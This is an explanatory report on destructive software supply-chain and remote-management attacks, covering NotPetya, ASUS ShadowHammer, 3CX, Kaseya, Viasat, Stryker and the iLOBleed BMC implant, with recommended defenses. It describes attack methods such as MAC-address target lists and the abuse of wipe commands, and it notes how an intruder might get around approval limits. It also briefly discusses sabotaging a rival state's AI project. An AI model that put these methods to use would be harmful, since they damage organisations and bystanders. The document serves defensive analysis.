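Maersk chose to rebuild its systems because decrypting the machines was impractical. A former Maersk security chief recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that Microsoft broke the encryption but would have had to treat each device separately.

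Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. In remarks reported by CIO Dive, he said this would normally take at least six months. Other accounts describe a longer recovery. Idaho National Laboratory says that Maersk restored its global applications and some business functions after 13 days and needed several weeks for the rest. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding everything took five weeks and that NotPetya had infected more than 60,000 PCs.

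Maersk probably replaced most of its machines in about ten days and took a month or more to recover completely. It could replace them that fast because NotPetya destroyed data and software but didn't wreck hardware on a large scale, and because ordinary office computers were quick to buy. Nuance also had to replace 7,600 servers and 9,000 workstations. At Heritage Valley, essential medical systems were unavailable for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month.

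### Attribution and the 2020 indictment

In 2017, ESET linked the attack to a group it called TeleBots, which had carried out earlier attacks on Ukraine through software suppliers. Britain publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, and the White House did the same hours later. Russia denied responsibility and said that Russian companies were among the victims.

On 15 October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) identifies the unit as TeleBots and accuses four of the officers of developing parts of NotPetya. The individual acts it lists for the other two concern different operations, but all six face the same seven counts, including conspiracy and damaging protected computers.

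The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), places NotPetya in a series of attacks on Ukraine. It alleges that the unit cut power to more than 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 and attacked the finance ministry a year later, and that the officers acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties". This describes recklessness and does not establish that the GRU wanted to damage Maersk or Merck. No court has tested the indictment's accusations at trial, but it gives far more detail than the US government published when it attributed the SolarWinds attack.

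### Who paid for the damage?

Cyber insurance covered only 3% of NotPetya's global cost, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank. Some companies therefore claimed under their general property policies. Insurers refused several of these claims because the policies excluded acts of war.

The food company Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and it sued its insurer, Zurich, over a $100 million claim. Wood (2022) reported in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* that they settled on 27 October 2022, the day their trial was due to close. Neither side disclosed the terms, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the attack was an act of war.

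Merck's insurance policies covered the destruction of computer data but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers argued that "hostile" included any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. By the time of the appeal, just under $700 million was in dispute.

A trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting company and its civilian customers, even if a government had ordered it. The courts therefore did not need to decide who was behind NotPetya. Courts in New Jersey read exclusions narrowly, and the trial judge had noted that the insurers knew about state cyberattacks but had not changed the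 exclusion's wording. The appeals judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so an attack that accompanied an invasion could lead to a different result.

The state's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck settled confidentially with the remaining insurers in January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) noted that insurers had already proposed new war exclusions. A company with a revised policy may therefore have less protection against a similar attack than Merck had.

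## Can an attack through a mass update be confined to chosen machines?

Once NotPetya was running, the GRU could not control which computers it damaged. Two other attacks were much better confined. In 2018 hackers sent a malicious update to a huge number of ASUS computers, but wrote the code to act on only a few hundred of them. In 2023 hackers working for North Korea corrupted the desktop application of 3CX, a telephone-software company, and then went further into only a handful of the machines that ran it. The malicious code did not copy itself from one computer to another in either attack.

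### The corrupted ASUS updater

ASUS, a Taiwanese company, was the world's fifth-largest PC maker in 2017. Most of its computers came with ASUS Live Update, a program that automatically installed new applications, drivers and firmware. From June to November 2018, ASUS's own servers distributed corrupted copies of this program with valid ASUS signatures, according to *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), the first account of the attack by Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company that discovered it. Kaspersky's reports mention no firmware changes, but the attackers controlled a channel that ASUS used to deliver firmware.

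The attackers took a genuine ASUS program from March 2015, replaced part of it with their own code without changing the size of the file, and signed the result with ASUS certificates. They did not need to interfere with ASUS's build system, which is what the SVR did at SolarWinds. In a longer report the next month, Kaspersky suggested that the attackers had either copied the certificates or taken over a computer at ASUS that held them. ASUS signed its genuine releases with a different certificate, which required special hardware and which the attackers probably could not get. A PC that accepted only that certificate for Live Update would have rejected the corrupted copies, but the PCs accepted any valid ASUS signature.

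Some users noticed odd updates. In June 2018 one posted a screenshot on Reddit of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Someone in the discussion uploaded a file to a public malware-scanning service, but it was apparently the ordinary updater, not the file it had fetched. In September another user described a critical update with no name and a release date of March 2015. ASUS replied from its American account that he should scan his computer for viruses, which was unlikely to help because Kaspersky did not identify the code until 29 January 2019.

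Kaspersky told ASUS two days later. By then the attackers had stopped, and the current version of Live Update was clean. The journalist Kim Zetter first reported the attack publicly on 25 March, for the news site Motherboard. ASUS made a statement the next day, nearly two months after Kaspersky's warning (Tom's Guide, *Asus Admits Servers Hacked Two Months After Being Notified*).

### What the attackers had to know

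Every network card has an identifying number called a MAC address, which is normally unique. The corrupted updater compared the addresses of the computer's network cards with a list in its own code. If it found a match, it contacted the attackers' server and downloaded a second program. If it found none, it contacted no server and wrote a small file containing a date one week ahead. A company monitoring its network traffic would have seen nothing unusual from a machine not on the list.

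Kaspersky extracted more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples of the malicious code. The samples contained 14 different lists, with between eight and 307 entries each, and some entries appeared in every list. Certain entries paired two addresses because many computers shared one of them. For example, every user of one version of VMware, a program for running virtual computers, has the same address on its virtual network card. Listing only that address would have hit many unintended computers, so the attackers also required a match with a physical card.

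The attackers also knew their targets' MAC addresses before the updater reached them. *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, considers two explanations, that they had the list from the start or that they built it quickly during the operation. The changing lists are consistent with both. But a MAC address does not normally travel beyond the local network, so the attackers could not have collected these addresses simply by watching internet traffic. They probably needed earlier access to the machines or a nearby network, or records from someone who sold or managed the machines. Kaspersky could not say how they got the addresses.

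To disable one organisation's servers through an update that thousands of organisations receive, a state would need code that could recognise those servers. Getting the information to identify them may take a separate spying operation, and a list of hardware addresses goes out of date whenever the owner replaces a network card.

Confinement also hid the purpose of the attack. An update for a million laptops reveals little about the intended targets, unlike an email sent to trick a particular official. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* makes this point and adds that limiting further activity to a few victims makes discovery less likely. Mandiant found one of the listed addresses on a computer at a telecommunications company. The VMware entry suggests that another target was a software engineer, since engineers often use such programs for testing. Neither Mandiant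 nor Kaspersky has published a fuller account of the targets.

### Other vendors and the evidence against APT41

Kaspersky found similarly designed malicious code in signed programs from three other vendors, each in a different Asian country. They included Electronics Extreme, a Thai company that released the zombie game *Infestation*, and Zepetto, the South Korean developer of the shooting game *PointBlank*. In these cases, the attackers had tampered with the programs as the vendors built them. Kaspersky also obtained a corrupted copy of a linker, the tool that assembles a finished program from its parts. The linker added the malicious code only when a developer was assembling the program that the attackers wanted to corrupt.

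The corrupted games were less narrowly targeted than the ASUS updater. They shut down on computers set to Simplified Chinese or Russian. On others, they sent the attackers a description of the machine, including its MAC address, and waited for commands. An attacker could use such a program to build a target list for a later operation. The first ASUS targets could not have come from these games, however, because the samples Kaspersky examined dated from the end of 2018.

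Most accounts now attribute the ASUS attack to APT41, Mandiant's name for a hacking group that overlaps with one Microsoft calls BARIUM. Mandiant has high confidence that the group's members are Chinese and that they spy for the Chinese state and also steal for their own profit, often from games companies. Mandiant has moderate confidence that they are contractors and not government employees.

The evidence that APT41 corrupted the ASUS updater is less firm. In 2019 Kaspersky linked the attack to BARIUM through similarities with earlier operations, but said that precise attribution was not yet possible. Mandiant attributed only a backdoor to APT41. It understood that the corrupted updater had installed this backdoor, but could not independently verify that, and it listed the updater, the first stage of the attack, as unconfirmed. Kaspersky's longer report describes the same file as a backdoor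 that the attackers planted inside the network of a company they had broken into, so it is unclear whether anyone has recovered what the listed ASUS computers received. APT41 remains the most likely culprit, but the case rests mostly on shared code and methods.

### How one corrupted program led to another at 3CX

Kim Zetter's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* traces the attack on 3CX to X_Trader, a Trading Technologies program that banks and their clients had used to trade futures. 3CX had not bought the program, and Trading Technologies had retired it in April 2020. In 2021 hackers broke into Trading Technologies, added a backdoor to X_Trader and signed it with the company's certificate. They put it on the company's website in November, and it stayed there until the following August.

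In February 2022, Google's threat researchers discovered that North Korean hackers had rigged the Trading Technologies website to attack visitors. Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* notes that the researchers evidently did not realise the site was also offering a corrupted program.

In 2022 a 3CX employee downloaded X_Trader onto a personal computer. Nobody has explained why. The backdoor gave the hackers complete control of that computer, and they stole the employee's work login, which had administrator rights at 3CX. They used it to reach the two servers where 3CX built and signed its desktop application for Windows and Mac. They added a backdoor to several versions, which customers began to download in March 2023.

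Mandiant, which 3CX hired to investigate, said this was the first time it had found concrete evidence of one software supply-chain attack leading to another. Trading Technologies disputed the description because it had never supplied anything to 3CX. Therefore, 3CX could have checked the security of all its suppliers without looking at Trading Technologies.

Trading Technologies eventually counted 97 people who had downloaded the corrupted program. The security company Symantec found it at four other organisations, two in the energy sector and two in financial trading, but did not know whether the hackers had done anything in those organisations' networks. The published evidence does not show whether the hackers meant to reach 3CX or were lucky in who downloaded X_Trader.

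There is less doubt about who the attackers were. 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* reports that Mandiant had high confidence they were connected to North Korea. Kaspersky and ESET linked the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean group known for stealing money.

### Choosing victims after the update

The 3CX hackers infected computers first and then chose which ones to attack further, using their backdoor to see whom they had reached. Their code let them download and run more programs on every computer that had the corrupted application, as Krebs on Security explained. It could also collect information from web browsers.

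The hackers continued the attack on very few machines. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* describes a second backdoor, Gopuram, that they installed through the first. According to SecurityWeek, Kaspersky saw it on fewer than ten machines, mostly at cryptocurrency companies. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques, says that the hackers also pursued victims in the defence sector. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers stole any cryptocurrency before the attack became public.

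An attacker who chooses victims after the update is installed doesn't need to learn about their hardware in advance. But the code then has to communicate from machines that the attacker will never use, and any of their owners may detect it. The ASUS updater avoided this risk by not communicating from machines that weren't on its target list, and Kaspersky found it only after the operation had ended. By contrast, security companies exposed the 3CX attack within weeks of the first corrupted downloads.

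Early warnings could have exposed the 3CX attack sooner. The security company Todyl dates its first detection of the infected update to 22 March 2023 in *How the 3CX supply chain attack started*. Users also reported trouble about a week before the disclosure, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. CrowdStrike and two other companies published warnings on 29 March. 3CX received the outside report that prompted its investigation the same day, according to its *Security incident update*, and told customers the next day. Its notice said that antivirus products might have flagged the legitimate 3CX program and removed it.

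The alerts led to no public warning for about a week. Alerts about signed updates from a familiar company are easy to mistake for false alarms, and most of them probably are. The ASUS users who asked about their strange updates in 2018 waited much longer for an explanation.

### How narrow were the attacks?

Estimates of the size of the ASUS attack vary widely. Kaspersky found the malicious code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its customers and estimated that it had possibly affected over a million users worldwide. CERT-EU put the number of affected computers at roughly 500,000. The antivirus company Avira saw the installer run more than 438,000 times, according to iTnews' *ASUS releases fix after ShadowHammer malware attack*, though one computer could account for several of those runs. Symantec counted about 13,000 affected customers, according to an Associated Press report carried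 by The Western Journal. ASUS (2019) said only that "a small number of devices" had received malicious code, which is hard to reconcile with any of these figures unless the company meant the machines on the list.

The 3CX figures are even less precise. CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain* reports that 3CX claimed 600,000 installations and more than 12 million users. 3CX's chief executive thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the infected update. The security company Huntress found more than 242,000 3CX phone-management systems visible on the internet, but these were not necessarily infected, and the hackers had corrupted a different part of the product.

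| Attack | Exposed | Infected | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers that might have downloaded an altered update | Fewer than 18,000 customers; no published count | Fewer than 100 customers by SolarWinds's estimate; about 109 organisations in the whole campaign by the US government's |
| ASUS, 2018 | All computers using Live Update; no published total | More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers; worldwide estimates from 500,000 to over 1 million | Unknown; the known lists contain more than 600 addresses |
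| 3CX, 2023 | 600,000 customer organisations, by the company's count | Unknown; perhaps hundreds of thousands of customers | Fewer than 10 machines seen by Kaspersky |

Dividing the last column by an earlier one doesn't show which attack was most precise, because the units differ. The results are about 0.6% for SolarWinds, 0.06% for ASUS if the total was a million, and less than 0.002% for 3CX, which would make the North Koreans seem by far the most precise. The SolarWinds figure divides customers by customers. The ASUS figure divides network addresses by computers, and since some entries needed two addresses, there must have been fewer listed machines than addresses. The 3CX figure divides individual machines by whole organisations, some of which have thousands of machines.

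The figures also differ in how much of the attack they cover. Kaspersky's count of fewer than ten includes only machines it could observe, while 3CX has 600,000 customers around the world. In the ASUS case, Kaspersky's customers made up about 6% of the victims it estimated worldwide. If it saw a similar share of the 3CX victims, the true number could be well over a hundred. MITRE notes that the 3CX hackers' code waited one to four weeks before becoming active, so the attack was probably disclosed before they had examined many of the infected machines. The ASUS list records the computers the attackers wanted to reach, some of which may never have installed the update.

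Judging by the numbers, the attackers in each case could have gone further into many more machines than they did. A 2017 attack through NetSarang, a software company whose products hundreds of firms used, followed a similar pattern. Mandiant, which attributes that attack to APT41, observed infections in 13 countries but never saw the second stage at any victim. Other researchers found it at one victim, in Hong Kong.

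### The cost to everyone else

Thousands of people the attackers had no interest in still had malicious code on their computers. ASUS released a corrected version of Live Update and a tool to check for infection, and advised infected users to restore their computers to factory settings. Kaspersky offered a separate tool that compared a computer's addresses with the known lists. A user who found no match had probably escaped the second stage, but Kaspersky warned that there might be samples with other addresses.

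The two stolen certificates were also hard to revoke. ASUS had used them to sign at least 3,000 genuine files, so revoking them could have disrupted legitimate programs. A month after Kaspersky reported the problem, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

Bystanders in the 3CX attack were in a weaker position, because the hackers could send more code to any infected machine at any time. Trading Technologies told all 97 people who had downloaded X_Trader to delete it. 3CX planned to rebuild its network and set up a dedicated environment for building its software.

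A saboteur could use the same methods to limit a wiper to one organisation, and the result would probably be far less destructive than NotPetya. But only the attacker's restraint would protect other customers. The ASUS attackers changed their target list repeatedly in five months and could have added any other user in the next version. A mistake in the list would also do more harm if the second program erased data, because uninstalling it would not bring the data back. As after SolarWinds, customers who discovered the code would have to investigate and clean their machines even if the attacker had no interest in them.

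That work can continue for years. In December 2025 CISA added the ASUS backdoor to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as Arghire reported in *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool*, and gave federal agencies three weeks to find and deal with any affected copies. ASUS had stopped supporting the program in October 2021, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities.

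## What happens when the management tool itself is turned against its users?

The attackers who corrupted Orion, M.E.Doc, ASUS Live Update and 3CX had to get their own code into a vendor's product. An intruder who takes over a remote-management tool can skip that step and use the tool's own functions. Criminals did this to users of Kaseya's software in 2021, Russia did it to a satellite internet network in 2022, and hackers linked to Iran did it to Stryker, an American medical-equipment maker, in 2026.

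### Ransomware through Kaseya's software

Kaseya sells Virtual System Administrator (VSA), a remote-management tool. Many of its customers are managed service providers, contractors that look after other companies' computers. The contractor runs a VSA server, which sends instructions to a small program on each of its clients' computers. One server can therefore control computers at many small businesses that may never have heard of Kaseya.

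On 2 July 2021, the Friday before a US holiday weekend, attackers from REvil exploited an unpatched flaw in Kaseya's VSA servers. REvil's developers supplied ransomware to partners, who carried out the attacks. *Independence Day* (2021), an analysis by the British security company Sophos, explains that the attackers used VSA's own update function to send ransomware to the clients' machines. Kaseya required customers to exempt its folders from antivirus scanning so that VSA could work without interference, so the malicious program arrived in a place many antivirus products ignored. Some products still recognised the ransomware when it began encrypting files.

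The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of volunteer researchers, had reported the flaw to Kaseya in April. Kaseya was still working on a fix when the attackers struck, so even customers who installed every update promptly were exposed.

International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)* (2022) records that security specialists disagreed about whether this was a supply-chain attack. The attackers did not need Kaseya's build system or signing keys. From a contractor's point of view, this was an ordinary intrusion, in which attackers broke into a server through a flaw. But the contractor's clients received ransomware through a service they had paid for and trusted.

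On the day of the attack, Kaseya told customers to switch off their VSA servers and took its own hosted version offline. Shutting down the servers prevented further infections, but it also left contractors without the tool they normally used to repair clients' computers remotely.

REvil's ransomware hit about 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and, through them, between 800 and 1,500 other businesses, an average of 13 to 25 for each direct customer. The supermarket chain Coop had to close more than half its stores in Sweden, and the ransomware also reached 11 schools in New Zealand. REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices, but this was probably an exaggeration, since it would mean an average of over 600 machines at each of 1,500 mostly small businesses.

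REvil demanded $45,000 from most victims, rising to $90,000 after a week, and asked $70 million for a key that would unlock everyone's files. Sophos saw no sign that the attackers had tried to steal data first, and attributed this to the number of victims they were attacking at once.

On 23 July, three weeks after the attack, Kaseya announced that an unnamed "trusted third party" had given it a universal decryption key, for which REvil had demanded $70 million. In September REvil wrote on a Russian-language forum that one of its programmers had generated the key by mistake and sent it out with a victim's other keys, but the gang is not a reliable source. The United States later charged a Ukrainian man over the attack, and Russia arrested 14 alleged members of REvil in January 2022.

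The decryption key existed only because the attackers wanted money. A government that had found the same flaw could have sent a wiper to the same machines, and victims without backups would have lost their files for good.

### Viasat's modems on the morning of the invasion

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat had bought it from the French operator Eutelsat, but a Eutelsat subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the ground network from Italy. The satellite's customers included households, businesses and the Ukrainian armed forces.

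On the evening of 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder tried to log in to the remote-access gateway that administrators used to reach the KA-SAT servers that controlled customers' modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that the first attempts failed, but that the intruder found a working login hours later. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that the attackers sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in their memory. From about 04:15 UTC, shortly after 6 a.m. in Kyiv, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes. The attack disabled between 40,000 and 45,000 modems, at least a third of those KA-SAT served.

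SentinelLabs researchers soon found a wiper that fitted this description and analyzed it in *AcidRain* (2022). Viasat agreed that the wiper matched the program the attackers had run on the modems.

Viasat's accounts differ on whether the attackers used the update channel. In 2022 the company said it had no evidence that they had used or compromised its normal process for updating modems. In 2023 its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said that they had reached a server that delivered software updates and had used it to send the wiper, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The later account draws on a longer investigation, but both could be true if the attackers used the server without altering any genuine update. In either case, the modems ran the command because it came from inside the operator's own network.

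The attackers also tried to stop Viasat from restoring service. They flooded its servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes so that disconnected modems could not reconnect, and they targeted particular terminals to keep them offline. The flooding continued for several weeks. Viasat had described malicious traffic in its first report, but Gregory Falco, a co-author of a Johns Hopkins study of the attack, told *Aerospace America* that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for Viasat's version. The flood very probably happened, since Colaluca later gave much more detail with a US National Security Agency official beside him on stage.

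The mass wiping began only about half a day after the first login attempts. Colaluca said that parts of the attack showed a deep understanding of how the network worked, so the preparation must have taken longer. In 2023, Viasat still did not know how the attackers had obtained their login. It had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown flaw in the gateway, and had considered whether an insider had helped.

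Ukrainian officials told of a "huge loss in communications" as Russian troops moved in, according to CyberScoop. Yet Viasat counted only several thousand affected customers in Ukraine, compared with tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack also affected 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany. The Record describes them as malfunctioning, but the Johns Hopkins study reports only that about a fifth of Enercon's turbines in Germany could not be controlled remotely, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) mentions disrupted maintenance but no loss of power. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service, so the attackers may not have known either.

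The damage was limited to one section of the network that served mainly households. Viasat's government and aviation customers, whom the company managed directly, kept their connections.

Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but many modems took longer to recover. A factory reset could restore them, and an update sent by satellite fixed some. Viasat found it quicker to replace the rest, and shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors in the first weeks. The attackers had reached the modems from a single network in Italy, but someone had to handle each modem that the satellite update didn't fix. The company later moved the service to new infrastructure, which took about six months.

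On 10 May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia for the attack, saying that it took place an hour before the invasion and helped to facilitate it (declaration reproduced in Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina*, 2022). Britain made the same accusation that day (Pearson, *Britain, EU say Russia behind cyberattack against satellite internet modems in Ukraine*, Reuters, 2022), as did the United States, Canada and Australia (Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine*, 2022). The timing is itself strong circumstantial evidence, since few besides Russia had both advance knowledge of the invasion and a reason to cut Ukrainian communications that morning.

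### The wiped devices at Stryker

Stryker makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds, and has about 56,000 employees. On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, its staff around the world found that their computers and phones had been erased. More than 5,000 workers in Ireland were sent home.

*Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) relays the most detailed account, which the news site BleepingComputer obtained from an unnamed source. The attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest level of access. They then used the wipe command in Intune, Microsoft's remote-management tool, to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC. Companies normally use this command when an employee loses a phone or leaves. On the day of the attack, an anonymous source had also told Krebs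 on Security (2026) about the attackers' use of Intune. The wiped devices apparently included personal phones that employees had set up for work email.

A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, stolen 50 terabytes of data, and closed Stryker's offices in 79 countries. Stryker's website listed employees in only 61 countries. The reported count of 80,000 devices works out at about 1.4 per employee, which is plausible for a company that issues laptops and phones, while Handala's works out at about 3.6. The lower count is therefore the better figure, but it depends on one anonymous source.

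Stryker has not settled the matter in its filings to the SEC, the text of which does not name Intune or give a number of devices. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 11 March, the company reported a global disruption to its "Microsoft environment" and said that it had no indication of ransomware or malware. The next day, it added in a *Form 8-K* (2026) that order processing, manufacturing and shipping were still disrupted. On 23 March, Stryker corrected its account in a further *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, although the file could not spread. It also acknowledged that the disruption went beyond its Microsoft systems.

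Early reports that the attackers used no malware were therefore wrong, though they probably did not need any to erase the devices. The best official support for the claim that the attackers used Intune comes from an alert by CISA (2026), which responded to the attack by urging organisations to protect Intune and similar tools against misuse. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert.

Handala presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian activists. The security company Palo Alto Networks considers it a front for Void Manticore, a hacking group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry. Handala said it was retaliating for a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February, which killed at least 175 people. It also called Stryker a "Zionist-rooted corporation", perhaps because Stryker had bought an Israeli company in 2019.

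Stryker's medical devices kept working because they did not depend on its office network, but delayed deliveries harmed patients. Stryker said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that some operations scheduled for the week of 16 March had to be moved because personalised implants had not arrived. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Newmarker (2026) reported in *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* that the disruption lasted until early April and materially affected the company's earnings, which fell short of analysts' forecasts for the quarter.

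### Loud and quiet uses of a trusted channel

| Attack | Time taken to do most of the damage | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya, 2021 | Hours | About 60 direct customers and 800 to 1,500 other businesses | Universal key after three weeks |
| Viasat, 2022 | About 45 minutes | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | Network stable within days; replacing modems took weeks |
| Stryker, 2026 | Three hours | Reportedly nearly 80,000 devices | Disruption for more than three weeks |

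Unlike these attackers, the SVR needed its access to last, because it was using Orion to spy. It stayed for months and covered its tracks. The attackers at Viasat and Stryker gave up their access in a single morning, because the victims were bound to notice disabled modems and wiped laptops.

Attackers can use either software updates or management tools for loud or quiet attacks. The GRU sent NotPetya through an updater, and that attack was as loud as any. An intruder with a management console could use it quietly, for example to list a company's machines or weaken the security settings on a few of them. The Viasat attackers first looked at servers that showed how many modems were online, and the Stryker attackers tried to hide their commands. Until the destructive command goes out, a defender may be unable to tell a saboteur from a spy.

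Defenders have very little time after that. Viasat and Skylogic staff were already responding to the flood of traffic when the modems began to go offline, but they could not save them. Mandiant's median time to discover an intrusion is 14 days, which is far too long for an attack like this. Better monitoring could help in the hours or weeks before such an attack, but once it begins, the only useful protection is whatever already prevents one command from reaching every machine.

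Victims could repair the damage from all three attacks because the attackers destroyed data and settings but left the hardware physically intact. The delays came largely from manual work, such as distributing modems. A state that did the same to a rival's AI project might gain a few weeks, but the rival would know at once that it had been attacked. In the scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, this would count as an open cyberattack rather than covert sabotage. It might suit a government that wanted to send a warning, but it would be a poor choice for one that hoped to slow a rival unnoticed.

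### Limits on mass commands

CISA's main advice after the Stryker attack was to require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as wiping devices. Intune already had this feature. According to Microsoft (2026), the rule applies to commands sent by other software as well as those an administrator enters in the console. An attacker with one stolen account would then have to steal another or trick a second administrator into approving the request.

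The rule has a gap, since an intruder who can create administrators can also create the second approver. The attackers at Stryker reportedly did create a new administrator account. Microsoft therefore recommends that companies also require approval for changes to administrators' roles and for scripts, which can erase data just as the wipe command can. It also advises them to keep an emergency procedure for bypassing approval, with a review afterwards. Companies will need this procedure because an administrator may have to act when nobody else is awake, but attackers will look for it.

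Another defence is to limit what each administrator can control. Microsoft suggests restricting an account to the devices of one region or department, granting high privileges only for a limited time, and requiring sign-in methods that a fake login page cannot capture. If Stryker had split its devices evenly among ten administrators, an attacker who stole one of those accounts could have wiped about 8,000 devices instead of 80,000. The few accounts that still covered the whole company would need the strongest protection.

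A limit on how many devices can be wiped works even if the attacker has a powerful account. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) describes such a limit in Workspace ONE, a competitor to Intune. A company can set the tool to hold further wipes for review after, for example, more than ten devices are wiped in 20 minutes. The attackers at Stryker wiped about 440 devices a minute on average, so they would have reached that limit in less than two seconds. An attacker who stayed just within it would have needed nearly four months to wipe 80,000 devices. VMware, which previously owned the product, documented a separate cap on how many devices an administrator can select for one action, with a lower maximum for wiping than for harmless requests.

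These limits are easy to set up, and they would probably have turned the Stryker attack into a minor incident. But the management tool itself enforces them, so an intruder with a sufficiently senior account could presumably raise the threshold before starting. At Kaseya's customers, the attackers exploited a flaw in the management server, and a server under an attacker's control cannot be relied on to require a second approval.

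Stopping that kind of attack requires other defenses. Falco argued that Viasat should have verified every command as genuine, even those from inside its own network. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who examined one of the wiped modems, said that no single point of access should be enough to compromise an entire network. Both proposals would slow down routine work, which companies that manage thousands of machines bought these tools to speed up. The safeguards would also have to cover every route an administrator can use to reach a machine. A limit on wipes in Intune, for example, has no effect on commands sent through a server's baseboard management controller.

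## What can an attacker do from a server's management controller?

Anyone who logs in to a baseboard management controller (BMC) can do almost anything a technician standing beside the server could. The best-documented malware in a BMC is iLOBleed, an implant that repeatedly erased the disks of servers in Iran.

### A second computer inside the server

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before the main processor does. Only cutting the mains power stops it, according to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk by the head of runZero, a company that maps the devices on corporate networks.

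On some servers, the BMC has its own network port and cable. On others, it shares the server's network card, so one cable carries traffic for both. Staff who write firewall rules for a server with a shared card may not realise that the same rules also affect who can reach its BMC.

Anyone logged in to a BMC can see the server's screen, type as if at its keyboard, and switch it on or off. They can also present a file to the server as a USB drive and start the server from it. An attacker could use these ordinary functions to erase the disks, install a different operating system or keep switching the server off. Some BMCs can also read and change part of the server's memory. In 2019 researchers used this ability to read the encryption keys from the memory of an HPE server that NotPetya had locked. Administrators can configure some servers to block this memory access.

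Antivirus programs on the server cannot inspect the BMC's code, which is stored separately and runs on its own chip. They may detect an effect of an attack, such as an unexpected restart, but not its cause. If the attacker boots the server from another disk image, the antivirus programs do not run at all.

The barrier is weaker in the other direction, from the server to the BMC. On many servers, a program with administrator rights can manage the BMC without knowing its password, so an intruder who has taken over the server can try to infect the BMC even if its network cable is unplugged. The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) quotes a warning about this from the researchers who found iLOBleed.

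Each BMC controls only one server, so an attacker who wants to disable thousands of servers must reach thousands of BMCs. Companies often put BMCs on one network and manage them together, which makes them easier to reach. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, cites an analysis in which BMCs offered a way to control an organisation's entire cloud of more than 25,000 virtualised servers.

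### iLOBleed

Hewlett Packard Enterprise calls its BMC Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO. On 28 December 2021 Amnpardaz, the Tehran company behind the Padvish antivirus program, reported that it had found malware in the iLO firmware of Iranian organisations' servers. Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). This was the first publicly documented case of malware in iLO firmware.

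The attackers had altered several of the firmware's original modules. When an administrator tried to install a newer version, the implant blocked the upgrade but made it appear successful by displaying the new version number and adding matching entries to the log. Reinstalling the server's operating system did not remove the implant either, because that changes only the server's disks.

The imitation had one visible fault. HPE had redesigned iLO's web pages, but the implant displayed the new version number on a page with the old design. Amnpardaz's screenshots, which Eclypsium reproduces, show an infected login page that gives its version as 2.55 but looks like version 2.30. This may have been an administrator's only clue, according to TechTarget's *Threat actors target HPE iLO hardware with rootkit attack*.

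The attackers used the implant to erase the servers' disks. They also set it to repeat the wiping at intervals, so an owner who rebuilt a server could lose everything again.

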